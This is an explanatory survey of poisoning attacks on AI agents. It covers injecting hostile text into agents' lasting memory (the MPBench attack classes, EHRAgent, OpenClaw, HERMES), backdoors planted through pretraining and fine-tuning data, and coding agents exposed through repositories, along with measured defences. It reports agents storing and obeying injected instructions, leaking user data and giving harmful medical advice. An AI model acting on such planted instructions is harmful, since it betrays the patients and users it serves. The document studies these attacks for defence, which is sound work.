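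When told in general terms to look for anything risky, GPT-4o still flagged 123 attack questions on MIMIC-III and 121 on eICU. It also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions on MIMIC-III, which would make the agent useless to most of its users. On eICU, it flagged only 3 of 50 harmless questions.

Dong and colleagues conclude that screening is either too narrow or too prone to false alarms. Their eICU result is better than that suggests, since the general instruction caught 90% of attack questions while wrongly flagging 6% of the harmless ones. It missed 14 attack questions, or one or two for each pair of drugs. The screening test did not measure whether so few would still poison the agent's answers.

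Searching the memory for poisoned records afterwards looks less promising. Their embeddings were so mixed in with those of genuine records that Dong and colleagues saw no way to separate them by similarity.

### A trust score for memories

Sunil and colleagues built a defence that gives each candidate memory a trust score between 0 and 1. A language model checks whether the program is safe and relevant to the question. Other checks compare the answer with the benchmark's answer key and look for phrases typical of known attacks. Failed checks lower the score, and only records with a high enough score enter memory. Scores fall as stored records age, and the agent ignores any record whose score drops too low.

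The researchers tested the defence with 101 poisoned questions and two models. In each run, the same model served as both agent and guard.

| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate memories | 23 | 151 |
| Rejected | 23 | 69 |
| Highest score among rejected | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Accepted | 0 | 82 |
| Score of accepted memories | none accepted | 1.0 for all |
| Poisoned memories among those accepted | 0 | 54 |

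With GPT-4o-mini, the memory contained no poisoned entries because the agent stored nothing in it. Only two of the 23 rejected candidates came from the poisoned questions, and the guard had probably stopped most of the other poisoned questions at an earlier stage. Storing nothing protects an agent from this attack, but it also removes the benefit of a memory.

With Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54 of the 82 accepted memories were poisoned. The poisoned and harmless memories all had a trust score of 1.0, so no threshold could have separated them. For the same reason, filtering by trust at retrieval removed none of them.

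Some of this failure may be due to the software. All 54 poisoned records contained a marker word that the defence's keyword filter was supposed to look for. An answer about the wrong patient should also usually have failed the comparison with the answer key. Either these checks did not run as described or they had too little effect on the score.

### Why confidence is a poor measure of safety

Sunil and colleagues describe the result as a "confidence filter" that let in well-phrased attacks because the model was confident in them. The guard could judge whether a program was harmless and whether it followed from the record's reasoning. A poisoned record can pass both checks, because its program only reads data and would be sensible if the patient's records really were where the attacker claims. The guard could not establish that this claim was false by rereading the record. Using the same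 model as both agent and guard made the problem worse, because the guard was likely to accept a claim that the agent had already accepted.

Language models' confidence is unreliable even without an attacker. In the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average, and by more on hard tasks. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Models contain fairly accurate internal information about whether they are right, but it is almost unrelated to the internal signal that controls the confidence they state.

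A common way to measure this is the Brier score. If a model states probability p for each of N answers, and o is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, the score is

B = (1/N) Σ (p − o)²

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant and Huang, 2026) tested 15 frontier models and scored the confidence they stated in their answers. Lower scores are better, and a model that is always certain and always right scores 0. The best two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, about twice the random baseline of 0.1875, which is the score for guessing among four options and always stating a probability of 25%. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, so a hospital could not choose a guard by accuracy alone.

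The trust score was far off when treated as a probability that a memory was clean, though it was not meant as one. It was 1 for all 82 memories that Gemini accepted, but 54 of them were poisoned. The resulting Brier score is 54/82, or 0.66, which is worse than the 0.25 from assigning 50% to every memory.

Better calibration would not be enough. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. This is an average over a set of questions, and an attacker can send only the kind on which the model is confidently wrong.

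Model judges also let many of an agent's own mistakes into memory. Xiong and colleagues used a model to decide which of EHRAgent's cases to store, and accuracy rose to 31.35%, compared with 13.04% when the agent stored everything. But the judge added 1,781 cases in a run where the agent can have answered only about 750 questions correctly, so well over half of the cases it approved were wrong.

In tests by Liu and colleagues, a model auditor gave very uneven protection against MINJA. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it cut the attack's action success on MIMIC-III from 66.67% to 4.20%, but on eICU action success was higher with the auditor (100%) than without it (62.50%). With GPT-5.4-mini, it cut action success on eICU from 90.71% to 72.70% and made almost no difference on MIMIC-III. The small undefended samples may account for part of this variation, but an auditor that lets the attack succeed every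 time on one dataset is a weak safeguard.

Sunil and colleagues propose checking a claimed redirection against a trusted database before storing it. To catch swapped patients, ordinary software could more simply compare the patient number in the user's question with the one in the agent's program. Swapped drugs would be harder to catch this way, because a correct program may search for a drug under a different name from the one the doctor typed.

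## How does text from web pages and documents end up in an agent's lasting memory?

An attacker can affect an agent's memory without having an account with the agent if it reads outside material, such as web pages or emails, and saves notes about it. Dash and colleagues studied such attackers, who also cannot see the memory and do not know which model the agent uses.

The agents in these tests are general assistants that handle email, files and scripts. Attackers could use this route against EHRAgent only if a hospital let it read outside text, such as referral letters.

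### Four ways an agent writes to its memory

Dash and colleagues trace memories to four write channels. The model's input mixes the user's words with text from other sources, and the model cannot reliably distinguish the sources. The software then typically stores whatever the model selects.

The simplest way is through an explicit instruction to remember something, such as a preferred date format. When the agent doesn't check that the instruction came from the user, text in a document can trigger the same command through indirect prompt injection.

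Some agents also have a standing policy to save whatever seems relevant. For example, HERMES, an open-source assistant from Nous Research, saves the user's preferences, facts about the computer it runs on and notes on completed work without being asked, according to the company's *Persistent Memory*. Such policies tend to use vague words like "important" and leave the model to interpret them. They don't specify precisely which information, from which sources, may enter memory, so a false statement can qualify as easily as a true one.

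The third channel is compaction. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so agents summarise long conversations to make room, and part of the content goes into long-term memory. OpenClaw, another open-source assistant, runs a hidden turn before compaction in which the model saves important context, according to its *Memory overview*. Dash and colleagues find that compaction doesn't filter content by source. The instructions for summarising usually don't require the model to separate the user's words from text on a web page.

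Finally, an agent can turn a finished task into a reusable procedure, which HERMES calls a skill. Nothing inspects the steps before HERMES saves them. A hostile step that ran without an error becomes part of the skill, and HERMES treats it as proven when it later revises the skill. EHRAgent has a similar weakness because it stores every program that runs to completion.

### Six classes of attack

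Dash and colleagues sort the attacks by the weakness they exploit:

- *Explicit command insertion* puts a direct instruction to remember something into outside text.
- *Conditional command insertion* ties the instruction to an ordinary reply that the user is likely to give.
- *Salience-driven compaction poisoning* repeats a claim so that the model treats it as important when summarising.
- *Policy-conformant fact injection* presents a false statement as the kind of reference information that the agent's policy tells it to save.
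- *False precedent insertion* supplies an invented record of a past task, which the agent stores as its own experience.
- *Skill-procedure insertion* adds a hostile step to a task that the agent then turns into a skill.

Attacks in the first three classes contain a command or pattern that software could recognise, but false facts, false precedents and hostile skill steps look like legitimate content.

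### What MPBench measured

MPBench, a benchmark by Dash and colleagues, contains 3,240 attack cases and 2,997 harmless ones. Each attack class has 600 cases, except skill-procedure insertion, which has 240. In each case, the agent carried out an ordinary task that exposed it to the hostile text. If the attacker's instruction entered memory, the agent then received a related request in a new session. A language model judged the results of both steps.

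The researchers tested OpenClaw and HERMES with default settings, both running on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. OpenClaw did not turn tasks into skills, so only five classes applied to it. In the table, "influence" is the share of successful writes that affected the later session, and "whole chain" is the write rate multiplied by the influence rate.

| Attack class | OpenClaw: write | OpenClaw: influence | OpenClaw: whole chain | HERMES: write | HERMES: influence | HERMES: whole chain |
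|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.25% | 44.23% | 8.1% | 42.67% | 86.33% | 36.8% |
| Conditional command | 67.89% | 13.79% | 9.4% | 76.00% | 92.76% | 70.5% |
| Compaction | 45.10% | 11.31% | 5.1% | 85.17% | 69.86% | 59.5% |
| False fact | 8.33% | 5.93% | 0.5% | 64.50% | 42.12% | 27.2% |
| False precedent | 31.67% | 11.72% | 3.7% | 73.33% | 35.45% | 26.0% |
| Skill procedure | n/a | n/a | n/a | 58.33% | 61.67% | 36.0% |
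| Average | 34.25% | 17.40% | 5.3% | 66.67% | 64.70% | 42.7% |

For example, of 600 cases involving false facts, HERMES stored 387 and later acted on 163 (27.2% of the 600). At OpenClaw's rates, 600 cases would leave 50 false facts in memory and affect about three later sessions (0.5%). Averaged over all classes, the whole chain succeeded about eight times as often on HERMES as on OpenClaw.

Both agents used the same model, so the gap must come from their design. HERMES has a much looser policy on what to save. This matters most for false facts, because they contain no command and enter memory only if the model classifies them as worth keeping.

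HERMES also loads its saved notes into the model's input at the start of every session. The version of OpenClaw in the test read its memory only when the model called a search tool, so a poisoned note could remain unread.

Another reason, according to Dash and colleagues, is that HERMES compacts its memory at a low threshold of 2,200 characters. But Nous Research says that 2,200 characters is the maximum size of the notes file and that the file does not compact automatically. When it is full, the agent gets an error and has to remove or shorten something. Either the design has changed since the test or this part of the explanation is wrong.

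The exact rates are somewhat uncertain. For email, Slack and web browsing, the researchers put the hostile text directly in the model's input and labelled it as untrusted external data. The label may have made the agents more careful than they would be in ordinary use. Three of OpenClaw's five write rates also could not have come from 600 cases, so some of its tests probably covered fewer.

### Can a detector catch the text first?

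Dash and colleagues ran four prompt-injection detectors on the benchmark's texts, then retrained or adapted three of them for memory poisoning. "Explicit" here covers the three classes with a recognisable pattern, and "plausible" covers the other three.

| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms | Explicit attacks caught | Plausible attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 0.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% |
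| DataFilter | 23.00% | 53.33% | 28.86% | 10.74% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 45.00% | 68.33% | 28.34% |
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 1.00% | 84.44% | 42.50% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.67% | 5.33% | 48.33% | 46.66% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.00% | 8.67% | 72.78% | 43.33% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.60% | 2.67% | 74.45% | 42.34% |

PromptArmor did best overall, helped by a 70-billion-parameter model far larger than those the other three use. DataFilter flagged harmless text more often than hostile text.

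Dash and colleagues conclude that retraining brought no meaningful improvement. That seems too harsh on CommandSans, which caught more attacks after retraining, while its false alarms fell from 45% to about 9%. Still, no detector caught even half of the plausible-looking attacks. Like the guard Sunil and colleagues tested, a detector cannot establish from the text alone that a statement is false.

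A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but its effect depends on how rare poisoned documents are. Suppose that one document in 10,000 is poisoned and that an agent reads a million documents. PromptArmor would catch about 68 of the 100 poisoned ones and wrongly flag 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, or 9,999. The share of alarms that are real would be

68 / (68 + 9,999) ≈ 0.7%

A reviewer would check about 150 flagged documents to find one attack, and the detector would miss 32 poisoned documents. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 15,000 harmless documents.

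The 1% false-alarm rate is a rough estimate. The reported percentages fit a test on 300 harmless texts, three of which set off an alarm, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. Even at 0.2%, only about 3% of the alarms in this example would be real.

False alarms do less harm if the software only skips saving the flagged text. An agent could probably do without 1% of what it reads. Skipping flagged text would not help with attacks that the detector misses.

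### Other agents and newer models

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, the attacker sends an office assistant hostile content in emails and calendar invitations. The researchers adapted five published memory systems for the assistant and ran each with four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The agents' memories already covered a simulated working week of 32 events. Across 16 scenarios, each repeated five times, the agents stored the hostile content about 98% of the time, and the attack changed their later behaviour about 60% of the time.

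ExpeL was the least vulnerable system, at 28% to 63% depending on the model. It stores past action plans and uses them as examples, while the other systems mostly store facts. But ExpeL was no safer in general, since it followed ordinary prompt injections in 92% of tests.

Detectors again had trouble with text that was not worded as a command. PromptArmor, this time running on a GPT model, caught 85% of the attacks worded as commands but only 6% of those worded as information or polite requests. DataFilter caught none of either kind.

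*MemoryDojo* tested five memory systems with GPT-5.6-Luna, a model from 2026. The agent received one hostile tool result in its first task, then continued with ordinary tasks.

| Memory system | Hostile content stored | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks that carried out the attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.92% | 89.84% | 21.02% |
| Memora | 97.85% | 86.18% | 20.38% |
| Letta | 98.92% | 64.88% | 15.30% |
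| Mem0 | 60.75% | 56.70% | 7.90% |
| Graphiti | 98.39% | 33.43% | 7.76% |

Mem0 extracts facts from each session, which may have removed some of the hostile instructions. Graphiti stored nearly all of them but often failed to retrieve them. In one run the researchers inspected, it had saved the hostile text word for word, but a search returned only short facts that left it out. For these figures, the researchers did not tailor the text to each memory system. When they did, the last column rose to between 9% and 46%. The higher Letta figures given earlier for this model come from the tailored runs.

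A long history of harmless use weakened the attack. The researchers filled the memories with about 48 earlier conversations and then ran tasks from several areas of work. The attacker's goal appeared in at most 5.32% of later tasks, and in none with Letta. But with Memora, the agent carried out the goal at least once in 45.16% of runs, so a low rate per task can add up to a serious risk for an agent that does many tasks.

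The large difference between OpenClaw and HERMES may not hold for other models and tasks. *MemSecBench* ran 310 cases on both agents with GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3. With each agent's own memory system, the end-to-end success rate averaged 52% on OpenClaw and 53% on HERMES.

These rates are not directly comparable with MPBench's, because in some cases the hostile content arrived as a direct instruction in the user's own session. In the published case study, the later task also includes an instruction to search the agent's memory. OpenClaw was protected in MPBench because it rarely searched its memory, and it would have lost that protection in any other tasks that included the same instruction.

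MemSecBench also tested whether the agents could clean up their memory when asked. Averaged over all the set-ups, including ones with other memory systems, the agents removed or neutralised the hostile content in 86.3% of poisoned cases, but they did so without losing genuine memories in only 56.1% of poisoned cases.

*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) extends the evidence to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Instructions in outside sources entered memory in 66.9% of attempts on Claude Code and 73.7% on OpenClaw. Later attack success was 81.7% on Claude Code and 55.5% on OpenClaw. The 81.7% presumably counts only attempts in which the instructions had entered memory, since it exceeds the 66.9%. A defensive instruction in the agent's prompt substantially reduced writes to memory but gave little protection once the content was there.

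OpenClaw has changed since MPBench. Its *Memory architecture* describes origin labels that keep outside text out of the notes the agent loads automatically. However, text the agent writes from a web page during its owner's turn still gets the owner's label.

### Judging a memory before saving it

*When Agents Remember Too Much* also proposes a defence, AM-Sentry, that checks a memory when the agent tries to save it and again when the agent retrieves it. The check on saving has three levels of strictness. At the loosest, a language model decides only whether the memory might be useful. This level stopped very few attacks with GPT-5.4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

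At the strictest level, the model scores seven properties from 0 to 1, with higher scores being safer. AM-Sentry immediately rejects any memory that scores below 0.6 on potential for harm. For the rest, it calculates

F = 0.6C + 0.4N

C averages the scores for sensitivity and trust in the source. N averages the scores for four lesser properties, such as whether the content is verifiable and whether it contradicts other memories. AM-Sentry rejects the memory if F is below 0.4. Otherwise, a second model checks the text for signs that it has manipulated the first model.

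A memory from an untrusted stranger can still pass if its other scores are good. The defence therefore depends heavily on the model's judgement of potential harm, and weaker models judged this badly. With the strictest check, an average of 15% of attacks got into memory on GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 77% on Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the check at retrieval brought the overall attack success rate below 12% on the first three models and to 20% on Llama.

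When the agents answered questions and carried out tasks based on the simulated week, the checks made them only slightly less useful. With A-Mem, the system the paper analyses most closely, the stricter settings lowered a 0-to-1 score for agreement with the reference answers by 0.01 to 0.04 on most models. The agents chose the right tool about as often as before. Stricter checks reduced usefulness more with ExpeL, and Llama blocked many legitimate memories even at the loosest setting.

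AM-Sentry did much better than the trust score that Sunil and colleagues tested, perhaps because it checks where a memory came from and what harm it could do. But none of the attackers knew about the defence or tried to get around it, and the researchers chose the weights in the formula by intuition. A simulated week is also too short to show what an agent would lose over months of use, when some of the updates it needs will come from outside senders to whom the strictest check gives low trust scores.

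## What can poisoned training data do to a medical or coding model?

Experiments have shown that poisoned training data can make a medical model give harmful advice and make a coding agent write an attacker's commands. Standard tests of the models' abilities gave little or no warning in either case.

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. A poisoned document's influence on the weights is mixed with that of everything else the model learned from, so there is no separate record to delete, as there would be in an agent's memory. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) note in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that a developer may have to retrain the model from scratch. Until then, the fault reaches everyone who uses the model, whereas a poisoned memory affects only the agents that read it.

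An attacker who poisons training data must wait for a developer to collect the poisoned text and train on it, and may never learn whether the attack worked. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026) says that hostile instructions in retrieved text are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data for agents already in use.

Developers train most models in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous collection of mostly public text. In post-training, the developer teaches it to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and use tools. Post-training includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Customers can also fine-tune a finished model.

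### False medical text in pretraining

In January 2025, *Nature Medicine* published a simulated attack by Alber, Yang and colleagues on The Pile, a widely used collection of training text. The team replaced some of the text with false medical articles written by an AI. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, which quotes the paper, they used 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation to replace one million of 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or 0.001% of the total. The resulting model produced 4.8% more harmful content.

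If the 4.8% increase is relative, a model that gave harmful answers 10% of the time would give them about 10.5% of the time. If the increase is in percentage points, the rate would rise to 14.8%. Either change would be hard for one doctor to notice, but it could affect many patients if the model were widely used.

NYU Langone, the New York health system where the team works, reports that the usual medical benchmarks did not detect the poisoned models. Hackaday's *Examining the Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Data Poisoning* (2025) reports that neither adjusting the models afterwards nor letting them look up documents fixed them.

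The team's defence checks a model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, which is a database of medical terms and the established relationships between them, such as which drug treats which disease. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models. NYU Langone does not report the check's precision (the share of flagged content that is harmful), so it may also flag many correct answers.

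### The 250-document result

Alber and colleagues measured the poison as a share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share, at least for a simple backdoor. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). The larger models generally learned from more text.

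At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. They made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's, about 22 times as large a share, when it was trained on the standard amount of text for its size.

The planted behaviour was narrow. The model produced gibberish when the input contained the trigger. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it straight after pretraining by checking how improbable the model's output became.

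The 250-document result may not carry over to medical misinformation. The number of poisoned documents needed may have stayed constant because the trigger never occurs in clean text, so adding more clean text doesn't counteract it. With false claims about vaccines, a larger collection also contains more correct statements that contradict them.

It also does not show that 250 documents could make an agent delete patient records. The model would have to learn a valid command and use it in the right setting, which is harder than producing random text. The backdoor would also have to survive post-training, which Souly and colleagues did not test. In a related experiment, further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as inserting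 flaws into code, which earlier work had found harder to plant.

The researchers found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned two existing models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, on poisoned data that taught them to obey harmful requests containing a trigger. For Llama, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

### Can an outsider get text into the training data?

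Anthropic points out that attackers are limited mainly by how much of the training data they can reach, not by the number of documents they need. Graf and colleagues estimated how often text in public comment sections would end up in a typical pretraining collection. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comments on 3.4%. When they replaced the comments in their copies with test text, 71.9% of it survived the conversion of web pages to plain text. Standard filters for language and quality then let through 5.5% of the remaining pages. Multiplying the three gives the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds:

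0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

That is 0.13%, about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in one large training collection. At this rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the collection. The real number is probably higher, because the estimate assumes the attacker can use every page with comments. Moderators and spam filters would remove some of the text before anyone archived the page.

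Graf and colleagues also trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival, using pairs such as Pfizer and Moderna. The models became biased towards the favoured company, but instruction training on clean data removed much of the effect. About 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters, and less than 15% remained in one with 709 million.

### From gibberish to commands

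A backdoor planted in pretraining can survive all the later training that turns a model into an agent. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to teach the models to act as agents that write terminal commands. The attacker wanted the agent to write a command that would let the attacker run their own code on the user's machine and, in principle, delete data.

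The table shows results for the more effective of two kinds of poison. In the middle column, the trigger was ordinary text in the user's request. In the last column, the attacker had to plant an unusual trigger in material the agent would read.

| Parameters | Trigger in the user's request | Trigger planted by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
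| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These are the shares of requests for which the agent wrote the command at least once in 32 tries. Hu and colleagues chose this measure because an agent in use meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The chance on a single try may be far lower. If it is the same probability p for every request, the chance of at least one success in 32 tries is

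1 − (1 − p)³²

This equals 92.7% when p is about 8% and 10.5% when p is about 0.35%. The average for a single try would be higher if some requests set off the backdoor much more reliably than others.

Hu and colleagues counted the commands that the agent wrote, without running them on a real machine. A model acting as judge rated 98.5% of these commands as functional when the trigger was in the user's request and 93.7% when the attacker planted it, whereas the deletion command in the AgentPoison test would not have worked.

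The experiment also used a lot of poison, as a rate of 0.1% meant roughly 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, ten times the number in the gibberish experiment, the agent wrote the command for only 1.4% of requests with a planted trigger, again over 32 tries, and that figure comes from a single training run. This suggests that a few thousand documents can make an agent occasionally write a harmful command, but it doesn't show that they create a dependable attack.

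The attack became stronger as the models grew, whereas Graf and colleagues found that larger models lost more of the planted preference. One possible reason for the difference is that clean post-training never includes the trigger, so it doesn't correct the model's response to it. General training in answering questions could more easily disturb a slight preference between two companies. Both studies tested models much smaller than current commercial ones. The 4-billion-parameter agent was also weak, matching the reference command exactly in only about 12% of ordinary tasks, with or without the poison.

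### Medical models fine-tuned on harmful advice

Poisoned fine-tuning changed medical advice far more than the false articles in The Pile did, but the attacker also controlled far more of the data. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several models on summaries of 1,000 hospital discharge notes from MIMIC-III, paired with either normal or harmful answers, then tested the models on 200 other notes.

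The table shows how often each model gave certain recommendations after fine-tuning on normal and then on harmful answers. PMC-LLaMA is a model built for medicine.

| Recommendation | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | PMC-LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccine | 99.5% → 20.4% | 100% → 12.9% | 88.6% → 2.5% |
| Dangerous drug combination | 0.5% → 60.2% | 5.5% → 94.5% | 1.5% → 74.1% |
| Ultrasound scan | 49.5% → 97.0% | 36.3% → 100% | 23.9% → 84.6% |

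Yang and colleagues found that these attacks needed a large share of poisoned examples. For X-rays and CT scans, the effect levelled off only when about 75% of the examples were poisoned, and for vaccines and ultrasound it kept growing beyond that. These models had no trigger for harmful answers, so the normal and poisoned examples trained them to answer the same kind of question in conflicting ways. Someone who fine-tunes a model and then distributes it could achieve results like those in the table, but an outsider who slips a few records into a hospital's training data probably could not.

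The poisoned versions of GPT-4o scored nearly as well as the clean ones on three medical benchmarks. Two of the nine comparisons show drops too large to be likely by chance, although Yang and colleagues call the differences negligible. The model that gave harmful drug advice fell from 67.7% to 61.2% on PubMedQA, and the one that discouraged vaccination fell from 73.6% to 69.9% on MedMCQA. A hospital would struggle to use such drops to detect poisoning, because it would have no clean version of the model for comparison.

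### Agents trained on poisoned examples

Far fewer fine-tuning examples are enough when there is a trigger. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned agents on records of completed tasks, some of which showed an agent sending private user data to an outsider. They tested the agents on simulated websites and in simulated customer service, where the agent works through software tools.

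In the customer-service test, 40 poisoned examples among about 4,000 had no effect, 80 caused leaks in about 1% of tasks, and 100 caused leaks in 97%. A small error in estimating how much poison a dataset contains could make a large difference. With 200 poisoned examples, a model with 3 billion parameters leaked data in 47% of tasks, and models with 7, 14 and 32 billion did so in more than 99%.

An attacker can also poison these records without access to the dataset. Developers often have a strong agent perform tasks and then train a cheaper one on the results. Boisvert and colleagues used indirect prompt injection, placing hostile instructions in a tool or web page that the strong agent used, and the developer's own process recorded the agent's bad behaviour as training material. Training on those records left a lasting weakness in the new agents. They obeyed the same instructions in 100%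 of customer-service tasks and about 92% of web tasks, compared with 17% and 41% without the poisoned training.

The harmful action in these tests was sending data away, which an agent can do and still finish the user's task. When the researchers instead trained a web agent to go to the attacker's site, the attack worked in 69% of tasks, but the agent completed only 5% of its assigned tasks. Users might notice that failure. They might also notice if an agent deleted the records it was working on, though perhaps only after the damage was done.

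### Choosing and screening the data

Hu and colleagues recommend preferring trusted sources and giving less weight to anonymous web text. Yang and colleagues advise using fine-tuned models only from trusted suppliers, which for a hospital is partly a procurement decision. Both measures reduce the number of people who can tamper with a model. But content from a trusted source can still be poisoned, because a reputable website may carry comments from strangers and a developer's own agent can record poisoned examples.

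Boisvert and colleagues tried to filter the poisoned examples with four safety models. The table gives the share of poisoned examples each model caught and, in brackets, the share of harmless examples it wrongly flagged. "Supplied" means the attacker provided the examples, and "recorded" means the developer's agent produced them after reading hostile text.

| Safety model | Web, supplied | Web, recorded | Customer service, supplied | Customer service, recorded |
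|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% (0.1%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0.9%) | 0% (0.9%) |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% (0.6%) | 69.3% (0%) | 4.3% (6.3%) | 9.7% (6.5%) |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% (0.8%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0.2%) | 0% (0.4%) |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% (9.3%) | 6.6% (6.0%) | 7.8% (51.8%) | 20.8% (50.3%) |

AprielGuard had the only good result, catching 69.3% of the poisoned web examples, but it would still have left more than 370. In the tests with supplied examples, 225 were enough to have some effect and 454 were enough for a 99% success rate. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the harmless customer-service examples because they contained addresses and card numbers. Patient records would probably cause the same problem.

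Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that examples with little effect on their own can create a backdoor as part of a larger training set, which is another limit of inspecting examples one by one.

Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed cruder kinds of poison, including the kind that makes a model produce gibberish, but preserved about two-thirds of false claims. Rewriting would therefore offer less protection against medical misinformation.

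### Testing the finished model

General benchmarks are poor at detecting poisoning, but testing a model on the exact task can reveal poisoning that has no trigger. Yang and colleagues' 200 notes were more than enough to show that a model had stopped recommending vaccines. A hospital could run a similar test before using a model, but the test would need to cover the right subject.

If a backdoor needs a trigger, even a test of the right task may not reveal it. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the poisoned agents never wrote the attacker's command on an ordinary set of terminal tasks. The backdoor also hardly showed after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents work. It emerged once clean post-training taught the model that format, so testing only the pretrained model would have given false reassurance.

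Retraining on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored agents on thousands of clean examples, and the attack still succeeded in over 90% of customer-service tasks and all web tasks. They also tried reinforcement learning, which raised task success from 35% to 45% but left the attack's success rate above 99%. This training never penalized the leak, because the reward depended only on completing the task and none of the training tasks contained the trigger.

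Another approach is to look for traces of poisoning inside the model. One such method, Watch the Weights, flagged every attack in Boisvert and colleagues' tests, but it also flagged 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and all harmless web tasks. Yang and colleagues found somewhat larger weight changes in heavily poisoned models, but these changes are hard to interpret without a clean model for comparison.

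### Checking the answers

Yang and colleagues reworded the input to their poisoned models, a defence that had weakened AgentPoison on EHRAgent. This lowered the attack's success rate by an average of 43 percentage points on GPT-4o and 17 on Llama 3.3. When the attacker had prepared for rewording, the rate fell by only 10 points on GPT-4o and did not fall on Llama.

Asking a model to spot bad advice worked even less well. GPT-4's accuracy at telling harmful answers from normal ones was below 1%. Random guessing would give about 50%, so the figure may be only the share of harmful answers that GPT-4 caught. The harmful answers included plausible medical reasons, which probably made them harder to recognise.

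A knowledge graph has the advantage of not depending on a model's judgement. It suits a chatbot that makes general medical claims, such as that a vaccine is safe, but it would do little to protect an agent like EHRAgent. No medical reference work lists when a particular patient last received a drug, and a deletion command contains no medical claim to check.

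## How are general coding and database agents exposed?

EHRAgent reads little besides the user's question, its own memory and the hospital's tables, and it could do its job with a read-only database account. A general coding agent reads much more text written by strangers, and it needs permission to change files and run programs. In published tests of hostile content in software repositories (the shared stores of a project's code and documents), agents ran the attacker's code or commands in 9% to 84% of cases, depending on the task, the model and the software around the model.

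### What the agents read and what they can do

| Material | Who can influence it | Why the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Code and tests | Contributors, or someone who takes over a contributor's account | To change or run the project |
| Issues (bug reports and requests) | On a public project, usually anyone | To learn what to fix |
| Documentation | Contributors | To set the project up |
| Dependencies (outside packages the project needs) | The packages' authors | To install and use them |
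| Project instruction files | Contributors, or strangers who share such files online | To learn the project's rules |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever runs the tool server | To choose a tool |
| Database rows | Customers, staff and anyone else who fills in a form | To answer questions about the data |

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied Cursor and GitHub Copilot, which build agents into code editors. These agents can run commands on the computer through the shell, potentially with the same privileges as the editor. On many developers' machines, those privileges include access to passwords for cloud services and sometimes to live customer data. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025) describes add-on servers that also connect agents directly to version-control systems and cloud databases.

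*You Told Me to Do It* (2026) treats project documentation as a separate risk because developers build these agents to follow it. A filter that removed every instruction from a set-up guide would also stop the agent from setting up the project.

Some attacks make the agent write insecure code. The flaw does no harm until a developer deploys the code and someone exploits it, so reviewers and security scanners have time to find it. Other attacks make the agent run a malicious command, which can take effect within seconds.

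### Poisoned examples and insecure code

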